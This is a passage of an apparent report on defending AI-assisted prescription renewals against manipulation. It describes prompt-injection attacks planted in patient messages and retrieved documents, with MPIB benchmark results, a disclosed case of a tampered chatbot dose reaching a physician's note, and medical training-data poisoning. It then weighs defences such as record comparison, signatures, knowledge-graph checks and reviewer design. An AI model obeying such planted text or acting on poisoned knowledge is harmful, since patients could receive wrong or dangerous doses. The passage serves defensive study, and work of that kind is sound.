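The models chose the altered version 40.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse than guessing on the changes most likely to hurt patients, choosing the altered version in 61.7% of cases where it lacked a drug warning, 54.9% where it lacked allergy information and 54.2% where it gave a wrong dose. They chose it in only 11.9% of cases where its label marked it as out of date.

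Models picked whichever of the two excerpts came first in about 73% of decisions. In two thirds of their wrong choices, they said there was no meaningful difference between the excerpts. Most models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they had chosen correctly, so a reviewer could not rely on it.

These results are hard to apply directly to a working system, which might retrieve several documents and could decline to answer, because the models had to pick one of two documents. Some of the models were also very small. But even the best performer, DeepSeek Reasoner, which was right 78.2% of the time overall, scored below 50% on missing warnings and wrong doses.

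False content in patient records causes similar problems. The University of Nebraska Medical Center describes a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested language models on discharge notes, fictional cases and social media posts containing fabricated medical information. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026), the models could repeat false claims in realistic hospital notes.

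### When an attack succeeds but the harm is moderate

A model can follow a planted instruction without giving dangerous advice. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (*MPIB*), a standard test set, to distinguish between the two. Of its 9,697 cases, 1,226 are attacks and the rest are harmless or borderline questions. The planted text is in the user's message in 644 of the attacks and in a retrieved document in the other 582.

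The researchers tested 13 models with freely available weights on a held-out part of the benchmark. Their published rates imply that each model faced 67 attacks through the user's message and 64 through a document. Another language model scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. An attack counted as successful at a score of 2 or more, and as a high-severity harm event at 3 or more. The table shows four of the models without added defences.

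| Model | Attack in message: success | Attack in message: high-severity harm | Attack in document: success | Attack in document: high-severity harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| Meditron 70B (medical) | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

Attacks using altered documents succeeded in 38 of 64 cases against Qwen-2.5 32B and in the same number against Llama 3.1 70B. But they led to high-severity harm in only one case with Qwen, compared with 24 with Llama. A hospital that compared the two models only on attack success would miss this difference.

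Lee, Jang and Choi explain that an attacker who plants text in the user's message demands something explicit, so a model that complies often gives a concrete and dangerous decision about treatment or dose. Altered documents more often changed how the answer framed or cited the evidence. For the same reason, a defence can change the number of successful attacks without changing the number of high-severity events, or the reverse. With one filter for retrieved documents, the smallest MedGemma model had one more successful attack but two fewer high-severity events.

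The absolute rates are less reliable than this comparison within the document attacks. The judge's output was unreadable in 27% of cases, and the researchers counted all of these as worst-case harm. The unreadable cases cannot have been spread evenly, because only one of Qwen-2.5 32B's 64 document attacks counted as high-severity. Some of the gap between message attacks and document attacks may therefore come from the judge. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and in every document test the researchers assumed that the system had already retrieved the altered document.

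The most dangerous answers may also be the easiest for a reviewer to notice, so severity is only part of the problem. A tenfold dose of apixaban would alarm most pharmacists. More of them might approve an answer that cites a real guideline but omits a bleeding warning, even if it scored lower for harm. The benchmark did not measure how often reviewers would miss such errors, because no clinician had to decide whether to approve the answers.

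### A contaminated note from an earlier session

Some systems write a clinical note after a conversation and store it. If the note contains a false statement, a physician or the AI may later read it as part of the patient's history. The person who had the conversation could introduce the false statement, as could anyone able to edit stored notes. The note might list the wrong dose or record a check-up that never happened. The reviewer would see a note in the usual format, perhaps without the conversation that produced it.

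In March 2026 Mindgard disclosed that a tampered dose recommendation from Doctronic's public chatbot could reach the note prepared for a physician, as SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn* reported.

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told MedCity News that unsafe text from a chatbot "doesn't authorize a prescription". He also said in Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) that all of the company's programmes exclude controlled drugs, whatever appears in a conversation or note. That exclusion would have covered OxyContin, the opioid in Mindgard's example.

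Pavelle also pointed out that Mindgard had not tested the Utah system, which is built differently. According to Pavelle, that system identifies the medicine from the patient's records, can only renew existing prescriptions, and checks doses against outside databases. Garraghan said Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

The reply is a good answer to the fear that someone could manipulate the chatbot into supplying opioids. If ordinary software outside the language model enforces the list of permitted drugs, nothing the chatbot writes can add OxyContin to it. This is much safer than relying on the language model to refuse.

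However, the reply does not address what happens when a physician reads a tampered note. Pavelle told Axios that, nationwide, a licensed physician reviews any prescription before it is authorised. The chatbot's text cannot authorise a prescription, but the physician may rely on the chatbot's note when deciding whether to do so. Altered AI text can mislead physicians, as it did in the Pakistani trial. Mindgard's finding shows only what could reach the note, not whether Doctronic's physicians would have noticed the tampering.

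The exclusion of controlled drugs does not cover apixaban, which is on the Utah list. The Utah system's dose limits should stop someone from doubling the dose. But if a note wrongly records that the patient has had no bleeding, the renewal can pass all of these checks even though the decision to continue the drug is wrong. The drug is permitted, the dose matches the last prescription and the patient did have a prescription.

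Pavelle also doubted that anyone would have much reason to cheat, because there is probably no large black market for statins. That is a reasonable point about people who want drugs to sell, but a patient might also cheat to avoid an appointment, and someone else might do so to harm the patient.

### Tampering with the model or its training data

An attacker can also change the model instead of the patient's information. An employee of the developer could do this, as could a supplier that adapts the model for medical use. An outsider could publish false medical pages in the hope that developers will collect them as training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) warned about targeted false facts in medical models in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* warns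 that attackers can alter a model's behaviour subtly.

A model altered like this might recommend one company's drug too often, or recommend the wrong dose of apixaban only for patients with poor kidney function. The patient's answers, laboratory results and dispensing record would all be genuine. The reviewer could catch the dosing error only by knowing the correct dose or looking it up in a source that does not depend on the model.

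Alber and colleagues tested how much false training data this would take. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, according to NYU Langone. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that they replaced 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard language tests did not change. A hospital that chose a model by those scores would have had no warning. The researchers caught many of the harmful answers by screening them against a separate database of medical facts.

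### Why a low error rate gives little reassurance

An attacker can choose which drug and patients to target, and when. Accidental errors can also cluster, for example when a system handles one drug badly, but nobody chooses where they occur. A targeted attack may barely change the error rate across all prescriptions.

Suppose an AI system makes 10 accidental errors in 10,000 renewals, an error rate of 0.1% (all figures are illustrative). Someone then alters the guidance the system reads on apixaban, and 20 patients over 80 get the wrong dose. The overall error rate rises to 0.3%, which still looks excellent even though the rate among those 20 patients is 100%.

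An attacker can also choose an error that looks routine. For example, a renewal for 5 mg of apixaban twice a day looks ordinary to a pharmacist, even when the patient should be taking 2.5 mg. A reviewer's catch rate for accidental errors may therefore be higher than their catch rate for manipulated prescriptions.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A 1% failure rate might therefore be tolerable for honest patients who ask once but far too high for attackers who keep trying.

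Repeating a successful manipulation across many patients makes it easier to discover, if reviewers can recognise it. Suppose 20 renewals contain a wrong apixaban dose and physicians read a random tenth of all renewals. If they notice 80% of the wrong doses they read, they have an 81% chance of finding at least one. If the doses look so routine that physicians notice only 20% of them, the chance falls to 33%.

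Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of the Utah pilot, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. In 97% of cases, the first or second reviewer found the renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. This is encouraging for honest cases because it suggests that physicians and the AI usually reach the same conclusion from the same file. But if a patient has lied about a bleed and the physician approves the renewal based on that answer, the case counts as agreement. High agreement therefore doesn't show that physicians detect manipulation, and a manipulation that misleads both the AI and the physician slightly raises the agreement rate.

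## Checks that do not rely on the AI's own account

A physician and an AI system can agree on a manipulated renewal because both have read the same altered text. To catch this, a check has to use information or rules that the manipulation did not affect. For example, if someone has changed the dose in an AI-written note, comparing the note with the pharmacy's own record might reveal a change that even careful rereading would miss.

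Hospitals have long used a version of this principle. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), recommends that two people check certain high-risk medicines separately, without knowing each other's results. If a nurse holds up a syringe and says it contains 5 units of insulin, the colleague knows what to expect before checking it. ISMP cites studies in which double checks found up to 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. But in one simulation, nurses found 33% of dosing errors with a double check and 9% with a single check.

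Few double checks are independent. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse influenced what the second looked for, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

ISMP points out that a second person working separately will rarely repeat a colleague's arithmetic error, but that a confusing label can mislead them both. A manipulated output is more like the confusing label, so reviewers need to use separate sources as well as judge separately.

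David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly advises software designers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) to concentrate on fixed safeguards outside the language model that limit what the system can do. Developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and filters that look for known malicious phrases are weak because an attacker can always reword the text.

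### Six checks on one order

Suppose a patient takes 50 micrograms of levothyroxine a day for an underactive thyroid, and the pharmacy's dispensing record shows that dose. Someone has tampered with the AI's note, which now gives the current dose as 150 micrograms, and the system drafts a renewal for that amount. The table lists six checks that could apply to such an order.

| Check | Input | Test | If the order fails | Blind spot |
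|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulary limit | The drug in the order | Is the drug on the permitted list? | Software blocks it | A permitted drug that is wrong for this patient |
| Dose-range rule | The drug, dose and frequency in the order | Is the dose within the usual limits? | Software blocks or escalates it | An ordinary dose that is wrong for this patient |
| Comparison with the dispensing record | The order and the pharmacy's history | Do the drug, dose and schedule match? | Software escalates it | An out-of-date record, or a drug the patient should stop |
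| Interaction and allergy check | The order, plus medicines and allergies from the records | Does the drug clash with any of them? | Software escalates it | Anything missing from the records |
| Source labels | The origin of each fact behind the order | Does each important fact have a reliable source? | A reviewer confirms the fact | False information in a trusted source |
| Signature tied to the order | The order as approved and as received | Are the two identical? | The order is void | An order that was already wrong when the prescriber signed it |

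The formulary limit lets the levothyroxine order through, assuming the programme covers the drug. It is most useful when someone tries to obtain a drug the programme should never supply. Ordinary software should apply the limit to the order itself, just before the order leaves the system. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends a gate of this kind, which blocks any action outside the model's permitted scope.

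The dose-range rule passes the order too. It would stop 1,500 micrograms, but 150 is an ordinary dose, and a limit low enough to exclude it would also block correct prescriptions for other patients. Rules can be more precise when the right dose depends on something measurable, as the dose of apixaban depends on kidney function. But the software must then take the kidney result from the laboratory, not the AI's note.

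The software compares the order with the dispensing record, finds 150 in the order and 50 in the record, and holds the renewal for a physician to review. This check requires no medical knowledge, only a second number that the person who altered the note could not change.

To get that second number, the software should fetch the record directly, as Utah's programme does from a national network, and use the identity the patient has already proved. Ordinary code should then compare the doses. If the language model fetches the record and reports whether the doses match, the tampered note could influence its report.

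### When the record is out of date

When the order and the dispensing record disagree, either could be wrong. The record can be out of date for innocent reasons. For example, a doctor may have changed the dose last week, and the patient may not have collected the new tablets yet.

| Dose the patient should take | AI's note and order | Dispensing record | Effect of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
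| 50 | 150 (tampered) | 50 | Stops a wrong order |
| 150 | 150 | 50 (out of date) | Stops a correct order |
| 50 | 150 (out of date) | 150 (out of date) | Passes a wrong order |

The software receives the same two numbers, 50 from the record and 150 from the note, whether the doctor has raised the dose or someone has tampered with the note. No rule that uses only those numbers can tell the cases apart. Always using the record would give a patient whose dose was raised a third of what they need, while always using the note would give a patient whose note was tampered with three times the right dose.

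Someone therefore has to contact the patient or the prescriber. The patient may know who changed the dose and when, and the prescriber's office can confirm its latest instruction. The caller should take the phone number from the clinic's or pharmacy's own files, because a tampered note could contain a false one. If the patient might have supplied the false dose, it is better to ask the prescriber.

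The more dangerous case is when the doctor has cut the dose from 150 to 50, but neither the note nor the record shows the change. The numbers match, so the software raises no alarm and nobody makes a call. A match shows only that the order continues what the patient last received. To find such cases, someone has to check a source that would show the change, such as the prescriber's own record, even when nothing looks wrong.

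### Interactions, allergies and the source of each fact

Drug-interaction software compares a new drug with a list of the patient's other medicines, and allergy software compares it with a list of past reactions. If the AI system wrote those lists, its mistakes carry over into the checks. The software should instead take the lists directly from the pharmacy and the medical record.

Those records also have gaps, especially for painkillers bought without a prescription, so the system still needs the patient's answers. These answers should be able to add warnings but not remove them. If the patient mentions ibuprofen, the software adds it to the list. If the software receives a message that the patient has stopped apixaban, but the pharmacy supplied it last week, apixaban stays on the list until someone confirms the change.

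When a language model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a principle David C takes from a discussion between two software developers. Patients may ask for a higher dose but cannot authorise it themselves, so a system that has just read a patient's message should not be able to authorise it either.

This principle requires the software to record where each fact came from. In the levothyroxine case, the reviewer might see "150 micrograms (AI note from patient conversation)" beside "50 micrograms (dispensing record)". The higher dose has the weaker source, which is a good reason to question it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking the origin of any content that a medical AI system retrieves.

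The program that receives the data should attach the label, because a label written by the language model would be part of the AI's own account.

If someone has altered a guideline in the hospital's library, a label naming the library as the source will still be correct, even though the content may be false. The hospital could reduce this risk by keeping a protected copy of each approved guideline and checking that the AI system used an identical version.

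### A signature tied to the exact order

After the physician corrects the levothyroxine order to 50 micrograms and approves it, a fault or an attacker could still change it to 150 on the way to the pharmacy. A digital signature makes this change detectable. The prescriber's software calculates a short code from the contents of the order and signs the code with a secret key. The receiving software can check the signature without that key, and the check fails if 50 has become 150.

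US rules for controlled substances provide a precedent. Part 1311 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published in eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), required the following steps as of August 2026:

1. The prescriber or an agent enters the order, but only the prescriber may sign it.
2. The screen shows the patient's name, the drug, its strength and form, the quantity, the directions and any refills. The prescriber marks the order as ready to sign, and any later change to these details requires another review.
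3. While the details are still on the screen, the prescriber proves their identity in two of three ways: something they know (such as a password), a physical feature (such as a fingerprint) or a separate device.
4. The software digitally signs the order and stores it. Changing any of the required information after this cancels the prescription.
5. The software sends the order. If its content changes on the way, the prescription is invalid, although software may convert the file format.

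The rules also make bulk approval difficult. A prescriber may sign several orders with one proof of identity, but only for the same patient and only after marking each order as ready. A physician therefore could not approve renewals for 50 patients with one click. The rules do not apply to levothyroxine or apixaban, but a renewal programme could adopt the same steps.

One of the rules for electronic prescriptions could be improved. It does not require the prescriber's signature to be sent with the order. The prescriber's software may instead send a data field stating that the prescriber signed, and the pharmacy's software, or the last company to relay the order, then adds its own digital signature. If someone changed the dose before that digital signature was added, the order would be legally invalid, but the pharmacist might have no way of knowing.

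Comparing the two stored copies would reveal the change. The prescriber also receives a monthly log of their controlled-substance prescriptions. If any differ from what they signed, they must report it within one business day of discovering it. But by the time the log arrives, the patient may have taken the wrong dose for weeks. The rules also allow prescribers to sign with their own key and send the signature with the order. The pharmacy's software must then verify the signature on receipt. A renewal programme should choose this option.

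A signature proves only that the pharmacy received what the prescriber approved. If the physician trusts the tampered note and signs for 150 micrograms, the pharmacy will receive a validly signed order for the wrong dose. The comparison with the dispensing record therefore has to come before signing.

### Fixed rules in a working pharmacy

Amazon Pharmacy has used fixed rules to constrain a language model in daily work. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that helps technicians retype a prescriber's directions in standard wording before a pharmacist verifies them. An error at this stage can be fatal, for example if "once weekly" becomes "once daily" for methotrexate.

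MEDIC gives its language model a narrow job. The model picks out the parts of the direction, such as the dose and how often to take it, and ordinary software assembles them into a sentence. MEDIC makes no suggestion in any of these situations:

- A part of the direction conflicts with a separate drug database.
- A part has more than one value.
- There is a dose but no verb, such as "take".
- The frequency is missing.
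- The medicine is a tablet or capsule and the dose is missing.

In a test on 1,200 past prescriptions, a rival model trained on 1.5 million directions made 1.51 times as many errors as MEDIC overall. But in the roughly 80% of cases where these rules allowed MEDIC to make a suggestion, the rival made only 0.58 times as many. MEDIC's overall advantage came from the rules, which stopped it on the hard cases, while the rival answered those cases with misleadingly high confidence.

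When Amazon put MEDIC into use, near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the previous system. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. A near-miss is an error caught before it reaches the patient, so the number would also fall if pharmacists missed more errors.

MEDIC can also compare the technician's version with the prescriber's original. It flagged 95.1% of a set of past errors but performed less well in live use, which Pais and colleagues attribute to unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data. Pharmacists had already caught the past errors used in the test, so the result does not show how well MEDIC would detect errors they missed.

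For manipulated prescriptions, a bigger limitation is that MEDIC treats the prescriber's direction as correct. If a manipulated order already calls for 150 micrograms of levothyroxine, MEDIC will pass an accurate transcription of it. Pais and colleagues suggest adding dispensing history in future, which would allow MEDIC to compare the order with what the patient was given before.

### Checking medical claims against a knowledge graph

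Checking the patient's records does not reveal whether someone has tampered with the model's training data. One defence is to compare the model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and a disease it treats.

Alber and colleagues tested this defence in their 2025 *Nature Medicine* study of false training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the screen caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and about four in five of its flags were correct. NYU Langone reports that it worked in near real time. The links in the graph do not come from the model, so the false training text did not affect them.

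As with the alerts in the Shanghai study, a much smaller share of the flags would be correct in ordinary use. Assuming for illustration that half of the test answers were harmful, only about one flag in 25 would be correct if 1% of answers in ordinary use were harmful.

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further in a system called FAITH. The language model GPT-4o breaks an answer into simple claims. Software then matches the medical terms to a graph of 3.4 million concepts and finds the shortest chain of links between the two terms in each claim. It scores the claim from −1 (contradicts medical knowledge) to 1 (agrees with it). The score depends partly on how the meaning of the links compares with the claim, because a drug can be linked to a disease either as a treatment or as something to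 avoid. FAITH's scores agreed with clinicians' judgements considerably better than those of other automatic methods.

FAITH leaves out any claim whose terms it cannot match, so a statement about an invented disease would not lower the score. The overall score is also an average, so an answer with nine claims that score 0.8 and one dangerous claim that scores −0.8 still scores 0.64. Zhou and colleagues keep the score for each claim, so a clinic could escalate any answer that contains even one low-scoring or unmatched claim.

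A knowledge graph can also help when the AI system has retrieved an unreliable document. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) gives the example of the false claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness, in these children. A checker that only tests whether the retrieved text supports the claim will accept it if the text contains the same error. The graph provides an outside reference for checking the claim.

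The graph itself can be wrong. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* notes that graphs are costly to maintain and may lag behind medical knowledge. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether someone could contaminate a graph built from published papers. Even an accurate graph of general medical facts would not catch the levothyroxine error, because the drug is a correct treatment for an underactive thyroid at either dose.

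### A second AI model as the checker

A second language model can check things that are hard to write rules for. For example, it might flag a note that gives 150 when the patient wrote "50" in the conversation.

A model can have the patient's details and make little use of them. In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a prescription and a profile of 20 facts about the patient, including kidney function, allergies and current medicines, and asked whether the prescription was safe. Without extra training, the models did almost as well when the profile was left out. Two models designed to screen chatbots for harmful content, Llama-Guard-7B and WildGuard-7B, caught fewer than 1% of the unsafe prescriptions. Llama-Guard-2-8B caught 97.4% but also flagged 80.3% of the safe ones.

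On drugs that were not in its training data, Qwen3-14B caught 83.2% of unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged 15.0% of safe ones before training. After it was trained to work through the profile field by field, it caught 96.0% and wrongly flagged 7.2%. However, the cases were fictional. Another AI model wrote them from drug references, and medical students checked only about a tenth of them.

Khosravi and colleagues also assumed that the profile was accurate. If a tampered note put "levothyroxine 150 micrograms" in the profile, even a model that used every field perfectly could approve the order.

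A second model could instead look for the manipulation itself. In the prompt-injection benchmark *MPIB*, Lee and colleagues used a small language model to remove suspicious instructions from text before the main model read it. When the attack was in the user's message, this reduced high-severity harm with Qwen-2.5 72B from 65.7% of cases to 50.7%, the lowest rate for any combination of model and defence.

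When the attack was in a retrieved document, a similar filter cut high-severity harm with Meditron 70B from 53.1% to 42.2%, but raised it with MMed-Llama 8B from 64.1% to 75.0%. Each change was only seven cases out of 64. Lee and colleagues describe the filters as diagnostic tools, not finished safeguards. A stronger model might do better, but any such filter has to process the manipulated text to clean it, so the attack may also work on the filter.

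How the system questions the second model may also matter. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that language models do not reliably resist illogical medical requests, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the flaw. A model asked to confirm that 150 micrograms is correct might therefore agree even if the dose is wrong. It would be safer to give the model the dispensing record and the original conversation, and ask for the current dose without showing it the first model's answer. ISMP recommends the same precaution for people.

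The second model should be able to stop an order but not rewrite it. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic AI system, cites a 2025 evaluation in the UK's National Health Service in which a language model detected every case with a clinical problem but fully resolved only 46.9%, mainly because it applied guidelines without considering the patient's circumstances.

The second model should also not be able to release an order that another check has held. Then, even if a manipulation misleads both models, the comparison with the dispensing record will still catch the mismatch between 150 in the order and 50 in the record. False alarms from the second model can still delay correct renewals, and physicians may take the absence of an alarm as approval.

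## Designing the review so that the reviewer checks

Many automatic checks end by passing a case to a person, who must then find out what is wrong. Telling that person to be careful achieves little. The medical students in the alert experiment were told to check the drug reference every time, but they still followed 64% of the false alerts. The designs below change what the reviewer sees, when they see it and how much effort each choice takes. Nobody appears to have tested these designs on a queue of AI-written renewals, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

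### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In this design the reviewer opens the patient's records, writes down a decision (for example, "continue apixaban, 2.5 mg twice a day") and only then sees the AI's draft. If the two differ, the reviewer has to settle the difference. The reviewer cannot copy a draft they have not seen, so they have to read the records to reach a decision.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose cases, with a language model's opinion coming either before or after their own. The model then summarized where the two opinions agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were right 85% of the time when the model's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

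This provides no evidence that deciding first makes people more accurate overall. But the design is meant to help when the AI is wrong, and if the AI is usually right, average accuracy across all cases would barely reflect that benefit.

Deciding first makes reviewers look at the case, but it does not stop them from giving up a right answer when the AI's advice is wrong. The general practitioners in Goddard's experiment all answered before seeing the software's advice, and by a rough estimate still gave up a third of the correct answers that it contradicted. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports the same behaviour among five junior specialists, who sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's suggestion. One possible remedy is to let reviewers switch to the AI's answer only if they name the record that changed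 their mind.

Deciding first also makes agreement more informative. If a physician writes "2.5 mg" before seeing that the AI has drafted the same dose, the physician has reached that dose without relying on the draft.

Reviews take longer when reviewers make their own decision first, because they do the whole job and the AI saves them very little work. If an ordinary review takes one minute and a decision-first review takes four, using the slower method for every renewal would quadruple the reviewing time, but using it for one renewal in ten would raise the average to only 1.3 minutes. That much extra time seems reasonable for anticoagulants and for patients whose dose has recently changed.

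### Showing the source beside the draft

Reviewers are probably less likely to check information if they have to click to see it. The students often didn't open the drug reference, while the pharmacists in the Michigan experiment kept looking at the photograph beside the AI's advice. A screen for renewing apixaban could therefore show the draft next to the latest kidney result and its date, the dispensing record and the patient's own words, each taken directly from its source.

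Reviewers can miss a problem even with the right information in front of them, as nearly half of the students did after opening the right entry. Telling reviewers to check a specific item seems to help. ISMP cites a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for another patient. The nurses found 80% of these errors when the checklist told them to verify the patient's identifiers, and 15% when it did not.

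ISMP concludes that a checklist should name the exact items to compare. "Check the label against the order" is too general. For apixaban, the screen might ask the reviewer to type in the date and value of the last kidney test, which requires them to find the result.

A checklist also draws attention away from the items it omits, and someone planning a manipulation would prefer to change one of those. ISMP warns that a checklist's detail should not replace thinking about the patient. The main expense is connecting the systems that hold the records.

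### Alert fatigue

The simplest way to make a reviewer look at something is to interrupt them with a warning. But people tend to pay less attention to warnings after seeing many of them, especially when most were irrelevant. This is called alert fatigue. A pharmacist interviewed for *Evaluating users’ experiences of electronic prescribing systems in relation to patient safety* said that "people tend to close them down and want to move on".

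Alert fatigue is partly reasonable. A prescriber who has dismissed 19 useless warnings has good reason to expect that the twentieth will be useless too. Training alone is therefore unlikely to fix the problem, and the software has to give fewer useless warnings.

Scott, Shah and colleagues (2011), in *Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective*, tested how much more effective alerts are when they interrupt the doctor. They gave 24 junior doctors 30 simulated prescriptions each. Some prescriptions came with a modal alert, which blocks the rest of the screen until the doctor responds. Others came with a non-modal alert, which the doctor can see but need not answer, or with no alert. According to Becker's Hospital Review, doctors were 11.6 times less likely to make a prescribing error with modal alerts than with none, and 3.2 times less likely with non-modal alerts.

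Interrupting alerts were thus about 3.6 times as effective as the others. But 30 prescriptions are too few to tire anyone out, so the experiment only shows how well interruptions work on doctors who are not yet tired of them. If a hospital made every alert modal, its doctors would soon tire of them.

In daily use, clinicians override most rule-based alerts. A high override rate could mean that the alerts are bad or that nobody reads them. A recent trial in Kenya distinguished between these explanations for overrides of a language model's alerts. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model reads the clinician's notes during the visit and raises a red alert if it detects a serious problem. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had experts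 review 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them.

The experts rated 91.8% of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision was justified in 28.4% of cases. So clinicians often disregarded good advice, at least in part, and better alerts alone would not have solved this.

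It would make sense to interrupt the reviewer of an AI-written renewal only for a few serious conflicts, such as a dose that differs from the dispensing record. Other information can appear on the screen without interrupting the review.

### Making approval harder and refusal easier

Prescribing software commonly prompts users for a reason when they reject its advice. If a renewal programme works the same way, the physician can approve a draft with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, which makes approval the easiest choice at the end of a long shift.

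A safer design reverses this for high-risk drugs. The reviewer can refuse or hold a renewal with one click, and other staff then contact the patient. To approve it, the reviewer must give a reason. The weakness is that reasons turn into stock phrases, like the students' remark that the patient already took the medicine.

It is probably better to ask the reviewer for a fact. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing* describes an alert that appears when a doctor orders an antibiotic for strep throat without a positive test. The doctor can resolve it by removing the order or ordering a rapid test. Similarly, a doctor could be required to have a recent kidney result before approving apixaban, and could order the test if there is none. The antibiotic alert went through usability testing with a few scenarios, so its effect on prescribing errors is unknown.

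Demanding this much for every renewal would bring back alert fatigue, so the effort required should depend on the danger. *Effects of a computerized feedback intervention on safety performance by junior doctors* describes four levels of prescribing warning at a large English teaching hospital. The most serious blocks the order completely. The next requires the doctor's password, the third requires ticking a box, and the mildest only gives information.

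The evidence that refusal should be easy is indirect. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first considered running AI Consult only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and were uncomfortable taking it back, so Penda moved the check earlier. A physician reviewing a renewal is in the same position if the chatbot has already told the patient that the medicine is on its way. The chatbot should therefore wait until the review is over before telling the patient the outcome.

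Pay and targets matter for the same reason. If a company measures its reviewers by renewals completed per hour, each refusal counts against them. Making refusal easier will also delay more correct renewals, so somebody has to be available to resolve held cases quickly.

### Reviewing fewer cases, chosen by risk

Most of these designs take time, which a programme can find by giving routine renewals a lighter review. ISMP similarly recommends double checks only for selected high-risk medicines, patients and tasks, and argues that a few well-placed checks work better than many.

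In an example from ISMP about cancer treatment, a prescriber calculates the patient's body surface area, the health record recalculates it, and a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists check it again. Nobody confirms that the chemotherapy is for the right day of the right cycle. Another check of body surface area would add almost nothing, so a programme should find out which errors its existing steps would miss before it adds a review step.

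Sorting cases by risk requires predicting it, and *Doctor, would it surprise you if there were prescribing errors* describes the available tools for detecting patients at risk as not ideal. Deliberate manipulation makes this harder, because an attacker would want the case to look routine. The software should therefore sort cases by facts that the AI's note cannot change, such as the drug, the patient's age and the dispensing record. It should also send a random sample of apparently routine cases for full review. Even so, patients in the routine group are less protected than if a physician studied every case.

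The evidence for limiting how many cases each person reviews is mixed. A study reported in Pharmacy Times found 4.87 errors per 100,000 verified orders. Kevin Garey, one of the researchers, said that verifying more orders per shift increased the potential for errors. But the errors came from a voluntary reporting system, which misses those that nobody noticed or reported. A pharmacist who verifies twice as many orders will also make about twice as many errors per shift, even if they are just as careful.

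ISMP cites an experiment that found the opposite. Researchers planted errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, and staff found 95% of them regardless of workload or time on shift. This is better evidence on the catch rate, because the researchers knew how many errors they had planted. But it doesn't justify unlimited volume. A physician who approves 200 renewals in an hour spends 18 seconds on each, which isn't long enough to open a laboratory result and compare it with the dose. A cap would at least prevent this, though the programme would have to pay for more reviewers.

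### What makes a second check independent

For the riskiest cases, a programme might ask a second person to check. ISMP's independent double check requires that person to redo the work. For example, a pharmacist calculates a chemotherapy dose and prepares the syringe, and a nurse then recalculates the dose from the order before looking at what the pharmacist prepared. But in a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three quarters preferred to check together.

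Checking together does not seem to reduce errors much. In a study of 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, Westbrook (2021) found that double checks in which one nurse influenced the other reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies and concluded that the benefit of double checking remains unclear. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, ISMP replied that the review mainly shows a lack of good studies. Both conclusions are reasonable, because usual hospital practice differs from what ISMP recommends.

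How well a check works also depends on the kind of error. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses in a simulation caught every wrong vial but missed most dosing errors. Nurses checking alone caught 54% of the wrong vials. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by looking at it, but can spot a wrong dose only by recalculating it. A wrong apixaban dose in an AI-written renewal is much more like the dosing errors.

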